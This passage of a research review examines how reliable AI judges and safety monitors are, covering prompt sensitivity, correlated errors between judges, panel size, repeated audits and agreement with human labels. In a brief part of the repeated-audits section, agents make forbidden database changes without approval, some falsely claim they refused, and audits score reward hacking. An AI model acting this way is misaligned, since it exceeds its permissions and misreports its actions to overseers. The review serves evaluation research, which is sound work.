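A judge that ignored the policy would also pass this test, so the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were using the policy. Even the smallest effect of the lenient policy was several times the largest excess from a harmless rewrite, so these figures don't support the paper's description of the judges as reacting to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Still, if a monitor's verdict on one agent in eleven depends on where the policy lists its exceptions, the monitor will block or clear some agents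 because of how the policy is arranged.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a judge whose verdicts seemed to depend far too little on its instructions. The researchers took 1,000 conversations about health and reversed the criterion for each one, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% of the verdicts on Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those on LLaMA's did. Although people checked the reversed criteria, a small language model, Mistral 7B, wrote them, so faulty reversals may account for some of the failures. A judge like this could look very stable under harmless rewording because it gives much the same verdict whatever the rubric.

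### An item response model of judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design. An item response model estimates a student's ability from their answers to several questions, accounting for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. In this study, the text being judged takes the place of the student, and different versions of the judge's prompt replace the questions. The researchers used the original prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

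The model assumes that each text has an underlying quality θ, which is the same for all four prompts. The chance that a prompt gives the text a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here the threshold βₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α measures how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. If α is 2 and β₄ is 1, a text of quality 1 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4, and a text of quality 2 has an 88% chance. Each prompt has its own α and thresholds, so the model can distinguish the effects of wording from differences between texts.

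The diagnosis has two stages. The first needs no human ratings and asks whether the judge measures anything consistently. It uses two figures:

- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between texts rather than from uncertainty in the estimates. Choi and colleagues require at least 0.7.
- Prompt consistency concerns how much quality varies among texts that receive the same score. The researchers calculate this spread for each prompt and require it to differ by less than about 10% between prompts.

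The second stage, meant for judges that pass the first, compares their estimates of text quality with those from human ratings. It checks whether the gap between the best and worst texts is similar in both sets of estimates, and measures how far apart the two distributions of quality are.

None of the seven judges passed the first stage on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of news summaries but failed for coherence, where the spread varied by 29% between prompts.

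For AI-generated images, every judge had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96), but the judges always failed on prompt consistency and their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. For text, most correlations with human ratings were between 0.2 and 0.6. Choi and colleagues suggest that the image judges were assessing something different from what people assess, which rescaling the scores could not fix.

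Choi and colleagues reported at a conference that more detailed instructions reduced the variation between prompts from 22% to 16%, averaged over the seven judges rating chatbot dialogues. The paper recommends also asking for step-by-step reasoning, but the average with both changes was 17%, so adding the reasoning did not reduce the variation further overall.

The measure of prompt consistency does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typo made a judge raise every score by one point, texts that had shared a score would still share one, so the spread within each score would stay the same and the judge would appear perfectly consistent. An evaluator who relies on a fixed threshold should therefore also count the changed verdicts.

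### What a reliability of 0.7 describes

Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign of "fundamental model limitations". Zhu objects that the figure also depends on how varied the texts are, a problem known as range restriction. The study's own results strengthen that objection.

All seven judges failed when deciding whether a dialogue reply was understandable, with reliabilities of 0.34 to 0.53. Most of them passed on other qualities of the same replies, such as coherence, so the problem probably isn't a general inability to judge. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, and a single yes-or-no question limits how reliable a judge can be. Under the model's assumption that quality is normally distributed, even a judge that perfectly separated the better half of the texts from the worse half would reach only about 0.64, because it couldn't distinguish between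 texts within each half. Using four prompts can raise this limit a little. On the other yes-or-no criterion, whether the reply used a given fact, the judges only just reached the threshold, at 0.70 to 0.73.

The choice of scale also affected the remaining criteria. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, keeping the same judges and dialogues, average reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness rose from 0.80 to 0.93. A reliability figure can therefore change with the prompt, the scale or the texts, as well as with the judge.

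### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Creating altered test cases by hand is slow. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research institute RAND that automates most of this work. The user supplies a set of cases and a judge with its instructions. One language model writes altered versions of the cases, another can check them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one before it goes to the judge.

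Several tests make changes that shouldn't affect the judge's verdict. They add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter while keeping its content. Another test submits exact copies. To check whether the judge responds to changes that matter, the software rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. It can also edit an agent's log to add or remove a violation.

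The paper tests this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges graded student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on two sets of responses to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the text | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
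| None (exact copy) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only, three tests | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the layout does more harm than changing the wording, but their evidence is weak. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more damage than layout, as they partly acknowledge. The scores also measure whether a verdict matched the expected label, not whether it changed. On the essays, the judges matched only 38% of labels even when the text was an exact copy, so most of the failures after a layout change may not have been caused by layout. Many were also near misses, since GPT-4o's grades for the copies were off by an average of 0.9 points.

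Each test also started from only about ten cases, so one case can move a judge's score by ten points. The FORTRESS result still stands out, because the judges did well on exact copies but missed half of the cases where the correct verdict reversed. A test of stability alone would not have revealed this. However, some of the rewritten responses may not have deserved the opposite verdict.

To test the judges on agents, the researchers prepared 16 logs with violations and 16 without. People had to edit 14 of the 16 violations by hand, mainly because the safety training of the model writing them interfered. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11. Gemini wrongly flagged four of the harmless logs, while the others flagged one each. These differences of three logs are too small to rank the judges,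 but they show why the software measures missed violations and false alarms separately.

### Choosing verdicts for human review

Evaluators can also use swaps and rewordings to find individual verdicts that need checking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a way to give each verdict from a panel of judges a risk score without using reference labels. The score rises when the panel is uncertain, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the others' opinions, or when a different order or rubric would probably change the result.

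On 3,465 comparisons of chatbot answers, the majority verdict of 17 judges disagreed with human preferences 34% of the time. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, the rate was 19.5%. A simpler method based only on the judges' votes lowered it to 22.2%, so the swaps and rewordings can account for only a small part of the improvement.

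## Agreement between different judges and between repeated audits

An AI judge's verdict often depends a great deal on which model is used. Repeating or rewording the prompt for one model doesn't show how much, but evaluators can find out by giving the same material to another model.

### Two judges, one rubric

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tests whether training a model to write insecure code makes it express harmful views on other subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the models' completions of unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 was fully aligned. Haiku almost always gave the same score when it rated a completion again, but its alpha with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only 0.627. The two judges' scores differed by an average of 2.27 points on the 100 completions they both rated. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the completions either a 0 or a 10, compared with 39% for Haiku. The paper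 argues that the judges still agreed on which completions were more aligned, but their rank correlation was only 0.60, so they must have put many pairs in opposite orders.

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as judges, using the same 200 outputs for each of several measures. Alpha was 0.68 for the factual correctness of answers to questions, 0.55 for the factual correctness of summaries, 0.51 for faithfulness to a source and 0.42 for noise sensitivity. The paper suggests that short answers are easier to check than summaries, which can represent a source accurately in more than one way.

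Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so random noise can't explain the low alphas. A constant difference in harshness can't explain them either, because the judges' rank correlations were about as low. The developers read the cases with the largest disagreements and found that GPT-4o mini called an answer unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, even if the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. This difference lowers GPT-4o mini's scores only for answers that rely on inference, so it changes the ranking as well as the average.

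When each judge is consistent across runs but the judges disagree with one another, the rubric may contain a word that each judge interprets differently. More runs won't resolve this, so someone has to decide whether "faithful" covers what a source implies. The developers kept GPT-4o mini as their judge and argue that strictness suits public administration. That is reasonable, but unless the rubric also requires strictness, the standard will change whenever they change the judge.

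A clearer rubric won't help if one of the judges isn't capable enough. Gautam and colleagues compared local judges of several sizes with GPT-5 on the same safety audits. The smallest judge gave a low or passing rating to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged them again.

### Rewriting the instructions from human ratings

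People who rate texts rarely record their reasons, so a developer who wants an AI judge to apply the same standard often has only the scores. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the missing reasons. A reasoning model assessed each text 16 times, and the researchers kept the first assessment whose rating matched the human rating. Language models then used the reasoning in these assessments to write step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each grade. A matching rating doesn't prove that the person reasoned the same way, but the method can still work if the inferred reasons are useful.

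Four judges from different companies rated eight tasks with the old and new instructions. With the new instructions, the average intraclass correlation between the judges rose from 0.580 to 0.621, and their average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. In one example, people gave a story 2 out of 5 for complexity. Under the old instructions, Claude gave it 1 because the story was incoherent, while DeepSeek gave it 3 because it counted the story's surreal fragments as complexity. The new instructions required both to list the story's elements first and then judge how well the writer had developed them, and both gave it a 2.

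New instructions for rating how engaging a story was lowered agreement between the judges from 0.883 to 0.810 but raised their correlation with human ratings from 0.303 to 0.380. A second set of instructions, based on another model's reasoning, had much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vague original instructions had let the judges share a bias. If so, the 0.883 agreement, the highest in the study, came partly from judges making the same mistake.

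### Why models agree on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

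Shared training may not fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models, and an error in the answer key causes models that answer correctly to be marked wrong together. But if the answer key is right, shared mistakes make a second model less useful for catching the first one's errors, whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges of the others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise the correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

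Accurate models also agree because they are often right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure of similarity called CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but expected agreement is calculated from the two models' accuracies, assuming that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. They should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

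Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Because judges favoured similar models, choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid favouritism. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued, today's judges may have more mistakes in common than the models in these 2025 studies.

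### When both judges miss the same problem

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how accuracy and correlation combine. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both will accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and about 2.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. They could both accept at most 5%, in which case the weaker judge would catch none of the better judge's errors.

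This explains why choosing models from different families can help less than expected. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An evaluator choosing a second judge should therefore consider its accuracy at least as much as who made it.

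Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without reference labels. The evaluator asks both judges, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so judges can share errors without contradicting themselves.

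### How many votes a panel is worth

Many evaluators use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict or the average score. If n judges make errors of the same variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

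m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Here that limit is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In three tests, the judges compared short texts, for example to decide whether one sentence contradicted another. The reference label in these tests was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth test used preference pairs from RewardBench.

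| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Some of these errors may come from the rubric, because the prompt didn't define "contradiction" and the judges used that label far more readily than people did. But the errors were at least as correlated on RewardBench, which has no such labels.

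Attempts to make the panel more independent mostly failed. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective size from 2.18 to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 percentage points.

A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel was 72.0% accurate while its nine judges averaged 67.5%, so it would usually beat a judge picked at random. Kohli notes that this fits earlier work in which panels outperformed single judges, because that work compared panels with the average judge. An evaluator with enough reference labels to identify the best judge may do better using that judge alone. For six of the nine judges, removing just that one would have made the panel more accurate on MNLI.

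Panels also help when the judges have different biases. Averaging can cancel one judge's harshness against another's leniency, or a preference for the first answer against a preference for the second, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Disagreement among a panel's judges can help identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others, so an evaluator could send split decisions to a person. Unanimous verdicts would still need spot checks, since about 9% of them were wrong. Five judges provided about 90% of the independence of nine.

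### Running the audit again

All these comparisons keep the evidence fixed. Few studies of AI systems run a full retest, which gathers fresh evidence. Several studies repeat part of the process, but none of those described here reports a kappa between two fully independent audits of the same model, so there is no figure to compare with those from the DSM-5 trials.

Studies that rerun only the examined system find that averages are much more stable than individual results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran and scored the same agent five times. The agent's overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. About 60% of the variation in the overall score came from formal checks of whether the agent had completed the task.

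*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern when several agents repeated 50 tasks. Scores varied on 18% of the tasks for the most stable model and 46% for the least stable, yet the average change was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The estimate of instability also differed between sets of runs. The least stable model's scores had varied on only 25% of tasks in a separate, larger set that used the same settings and included those 50 tasks.

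When damage is rare, one clean run is weak evidence of safety. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on business tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and identified damage by comparing the database before and after each run, without an AI judge. Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would look clean 80% of the time. In 5 of 32 runs of one task, the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a change without the required prior approval. At that rate, ten runs would all be clean about 18% of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

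Perfect agreement between judges would not have helped an auditor who happened to see a clean run. It might not have helped with some damaging runs either, because models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change while saying they had refused. Khurdi points out that grading from the transcript would count those runs as safe.

Repeating an automated audit comes closer to a full retest because the auditor also starts afresh. Gautam and colleagues ran Petri ten times on each model, alongside their own tool, SimpleAudit. On Petri's 1-to-10 "concerning" scale, the score from one audit typically differed from the ten-audit average by about 0.4 points for models with their safety training intact and about 0.6 points for models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. On Petri's least stable scale, the differences were 1.5 and 2.1 points respectively, so evaluators need to measure stability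 separately for each scale.

These repeats used the same auditor model each time. Changing the judge often shifts every model's score in the same direction, which leaves the differences between models largely unchanged. Changing the auditor can alter those differences, because the auditor controls how much pressure the models face. With the strongest auditor in SimpleAudit, all the models with intact safety training got similarly low scores, which hid the differences the tool was supposed to measure.

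The information an auditor is given can affect audit scores as much as the choice of auditor model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran 20 Petri audits for most combinations of auditor, target and briefing, and three judges scored each audit. The judges agreed moderately well about the target's behaviour, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.75. But when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, one target's average score for reward hacking (using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. A short description of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of the increase. In another pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

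Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, and the increase disappeared when they described reward hacking differently. Differences in how two teams brief their auditors could therefore lead them to disagree about whether the same model reward hacks, even if they use the same tool and each team gets consistent results across its own repeats.

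## Comparisons of AI judges with human labels and known answers

AI judges can agree with one another and all be wrong, so evaluators also compare their verdicts with an outside standard. If someone can check the answer, the comparison measures the judge's accuracy. Otherwise the standard is usually a set of human labels, and the comparison measures only how much the judge agrees with the people who wrote them.

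Some oversight questions have answers that evaluators can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, whether a file was deleted, or whether a judge noticed a planted fault. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such questions with rating the quality of a response, where human judgment defines the correct label. Human judgment also mostly defines the correct label for harmfulness. Other questions involve both, such as whether an agent admitted to skipping files. A log shows which files the agent opened, but a person has to decide whether a vague sentence in its report admits that it skipped the rest.

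Which judge looks best depends on the standard, as Norman and colleagues found when they switched from human preferences to labels based on correctness.

### Replies to users with psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* tests AI judges on a question with no answer key. The researchers took 16 patient descriptions from the clinical literature, had a Claude model rewrite them as first-person messages, and sent each one to four chatbots. In one message, the user claims to have magical powers that green shadows are trying to steal. Llama answered with advice on using the powers and building a protective barrier.

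With help from clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, the researchers wrote seven yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it stigmatizes the user, validates the delusion, embellishes it, challenges it, fails to recommend professional help, gives other advice, or prolongs the conversation. Two people each answered all seven questions for the 64 replies, or 448 judgments per person, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They discussed each disagreement and settled on a joint label.

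Kappa against these joint labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, which was better than their average (0.66) but no better than the best single judge. Kohli found much the same with nine judges.

Agreement with the human labels varied widely across the seven questions. On whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, kappa was 1.00 for Gemini and 0.97 for the panel. On whether it embellished the delusion, the panel's kappa was only 0.34, as low as Kimi's worst result on any question. If half the replies embellished the delusion, a kappa of 0.34 would mean the panel and the human label differed on about a third of all replies. A developer who saw only the overall kappa of 0.74 might trust the panel to catch replies like Llama's.

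Pooling different questions can also inflate kappa. Suppose the right answer is yes for 90% of replies on one question and 10% on another. A judge that answers at random, but answers yes at those same rates, has a kappa of 0 on each question. It still matches 82% of the labels overall. Because half of the pooled labels are yes, chance agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.64. This score comes entirely from matching how often the answer to each question is yes. How much this affected the psychosis study depends on how common each answer was.

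The results for single questions are also imprecise. With 64 replies, half of them embellishing the delusion, the 95% interval around 0.34 would run from about 0.11 to 0.57. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 64 replies answer only 16 different messages.

Averaging over conversations can hide more differences in a judge's reliability than averaging over questions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with clinical experts on 10,000 replies to people seeking support. The judges scored too generously. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety.

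But the researchers averaged each judge's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating the intraclass correlations, so the results measure how well the judges compare chatbots, not individual replies. Suppose real differences between chatbots have a variance of 0.05, and each rating adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Two raters' scores for single replies would correlate at 0.05/1.05 = 0.05, while their averages over 1,000 conversations would correlate at 0.05/(0.05 + 1/1000) = 0.98. The correlation between averages is relevant to choosing a chatbot, but a judge used to stop dangerous replies should be assessed by the correlation for single replies.

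### How errors in human labels limit the comparison

Human labels also contain errors, so ranking judges by how often they agree with those labels can put them in the wrong order. Suppose people mislabel 10% of transcripts, whatever the correct answer is.

| Judge | Actual accuracy | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of transcripts, independently of the people | 90% | 82% |
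| Makes exactly the same errors as the people | 90% | 100% |

The judge that copies human mistakes looks perfect, and the judge that makes none looks worse.

When misconduct is rare, a few human false alarms can make a judge's measured sensitivity much too low. For example, suppose 10,000 transcripts include 100 true cases. The human labelers find all 100 but also wrongly flag 1% of the harmless transcripts, which adds 99 more. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 true cases, so its sensitivity measured against these labels would be 100/199, or about 50%.

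Researchers should therefore report, for each question, how well people agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with people, using the same cases and the same statistic. The psychosis study reports human agreement only overall, so readers can't tell whether the 0.34 for embellishment reflects poor judges or a question that people also found hard. The study's researchers suspect that embellishment is too abstract to identify consistently.

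The two figures are also not directly comparable. The 0.80 in that study measures one person's agreement with another, while Gemini's 0.75 measures its agreement with labels that two people had settled together, which should contain fewer errors. If a third person were as accurate as the first two and all their errors were independent, that person's kappa with the joint labels would be between 0.80 and about 0.89. Gemini was therefore probably behind the human raters by more than the 0.05 difference between the published figures.

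The human raters had no clinical training, so agreement with them does not establish agreement with clinicians. The study also does not test whether replies that break the criteria make users worse. Psychiatrists look for this kind of outside evidence when they validate a diagnosis.

### The alternative annotator test

No fixed kappa can show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each human annotator in turn. The test works as follows:

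1. At least three people and the AI judge label the same cases. Between 50 and 100 cases are usually enough.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each case, the evaluator checks whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. Ties count for both.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of cases on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
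4. A statistical test asks whether the judge's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, suppose the judge does better than one annotator on 10 of 100 cases, does worse on 15 and ties on 75. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.85 and the annotator's is 0.90. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05. If the annotator is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, and the judge wins because the gap is three standard errors below it. If the annotator is a crowd worker with the same labels, the allowance is 0.1, and the judge loses because the gap is only one standard error below it.

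That is reasonable when the aim is to save money, because experts cost more, but it's a poor rule for oversight, where experts may be needed because mistakes are dangerous. Calderon and colleagues let evaluators choose another value if they justify it, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason.

At least one model passed the test with some style of prompt on nine of the ten datasets tried. Results often differed between parts of the same task. For instance, when assessing photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about color but struggled with shape.

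A poor judge can pass the test when one label is very common. On one set of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also favored the top score and was the only model that did well on this question, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human scores. In a sample of 100 transcripts with one case of misconduct, a judge that never flagged anything would tie with every annotator on 99 transcripts and pass easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, which would be needed for testing a monitor.

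The original test also requires the same people to label every case, a requirement that Omar and colleagues remove. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of cases with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the test can rule out that this replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by more than 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, alpha with the judge's labels included must reliably stay above 0.56. Because this version uses alpha, a judge gets no credit for always choosing the most common label.

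Judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations that the researchers tested across 18 models and 20 datasets. The figure rose to 47.3% when each judge used its best-performing prompt, but trying several prompts on the same cases also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

One dataset of small photographs has known labels as well as human ones, which makes it possible to check whether the models that pass the test are also accurate. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test on a task where people rarely disagree, but weaker evidence for it on judgments of harmfulness.

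Both tests favor a judge that reproduces what human labels have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for unordered labels, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer, so it would repeat every mistake the majority makes. A pass also means little if the people barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

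### When more than one rating is defensible

People can disagree about a label without anyone being wrong. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a careful rater may think both answers are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing such a rater to pick one answer discards information that evaluators need.

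Suppose 20 of 100 raters label a comment toxic and 80 label it harmless. Perhaps all 80 think "harmless" is the only reasonable label, or perhaps 50 of them would have accepted either. If a website removes comments when at least half of raters see a reasonable case for calling them toxic, it should keep the comment in the first situation (20%) and remove it in the second (70%). Because each rater gave only one label, the labels are the same in both situations, and nobody can tell from them which one applies.

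Forcing a choice between labels can also make a good judge score poorly. If people usually answer "harmless" when torn and an AI judge usually answers "toxic", their answers will differ even when both would mark the same comments as ambiguous. Another judge may match people's answers without being able to identify which comments are ambiguous.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with labels that forced raters to pick a single answer could lead to a judge up to 31% worse than the one their own method would choose. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with these labels, and Mistral Small ranked second to last among eight models. Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers allowed for several defensible answers.

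These rankings depend on what share of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The researchers had to assume this share because the datasets contained only single human labels, and they took the range of possible values from the AI judges' own behavior. If the share was below about 0.2, one way of comparing the full spread of single labels did almost as well as their method. The experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong judge, but they don't show how often this happens with real raters.

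The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option. Failing that, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider defensible. The evaluator then compares how often people and the judge select each answer. If people select "toxic" 70% of the time and the judge selects it 60%, the squared error for that answer is 0.01.

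An evaluator who already has single labels can still use them. In the experiments, collecting both single labels and fuller ratings for 100 cases was enough to estimate how people choose a label when they are unsure, and this worked almost as well as having fuller ratings for every case.

### Error rates for decisions

Even when several readings are defensible, a monitor still has to block a command or let it run. On this view, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge makes the wrong decision, which a measure of shared ambiguity doesn't provide.

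The two positions are fairly easy to combine. Guerdan and colleagues want the person using the judge, rather than the raters, to decide how to treat ambiguous cases. For example, a company could decide to block any action that at least 30% of raters consider possibly harmful. Each case then has a correct decision under that policy, and the evaluator can count errors. But the company has to set the policy before anyone calculates an error rate, because otherwise the labelers will have unknowingly set it themselves.

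*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring judges that measure how often models misbehave by the average of their sensitivity and specificity. It rejects kappa for this purpose because kappa changes with prevalence, and because correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

Their argument starts from the formula used earlier for the share of cases that a judge flags:

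flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If two models' true rates differ, the shares flagged by the judge differ by the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks a real difference of 10 points to 6. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 broke a safety rule. The kappas below follow from their counts.

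| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Accuracy and kappa favor Judge B, which misses 43% of the violations. Balanced accuracy favors Judge A.

Which judge is better depends on the purpose, though Collot and colleagues call Judge A the correct choice. Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if each false alarm takes a minute to review but not if it shuts down a customer's system. Balanced accuracy favors Judge A because it weights a missed violation 917/83, or about 11, times as heavily as a false alarm. If only 1 reply in 1,000 were a violation, that ratio would be 999, whatever the actual consequences of each error.

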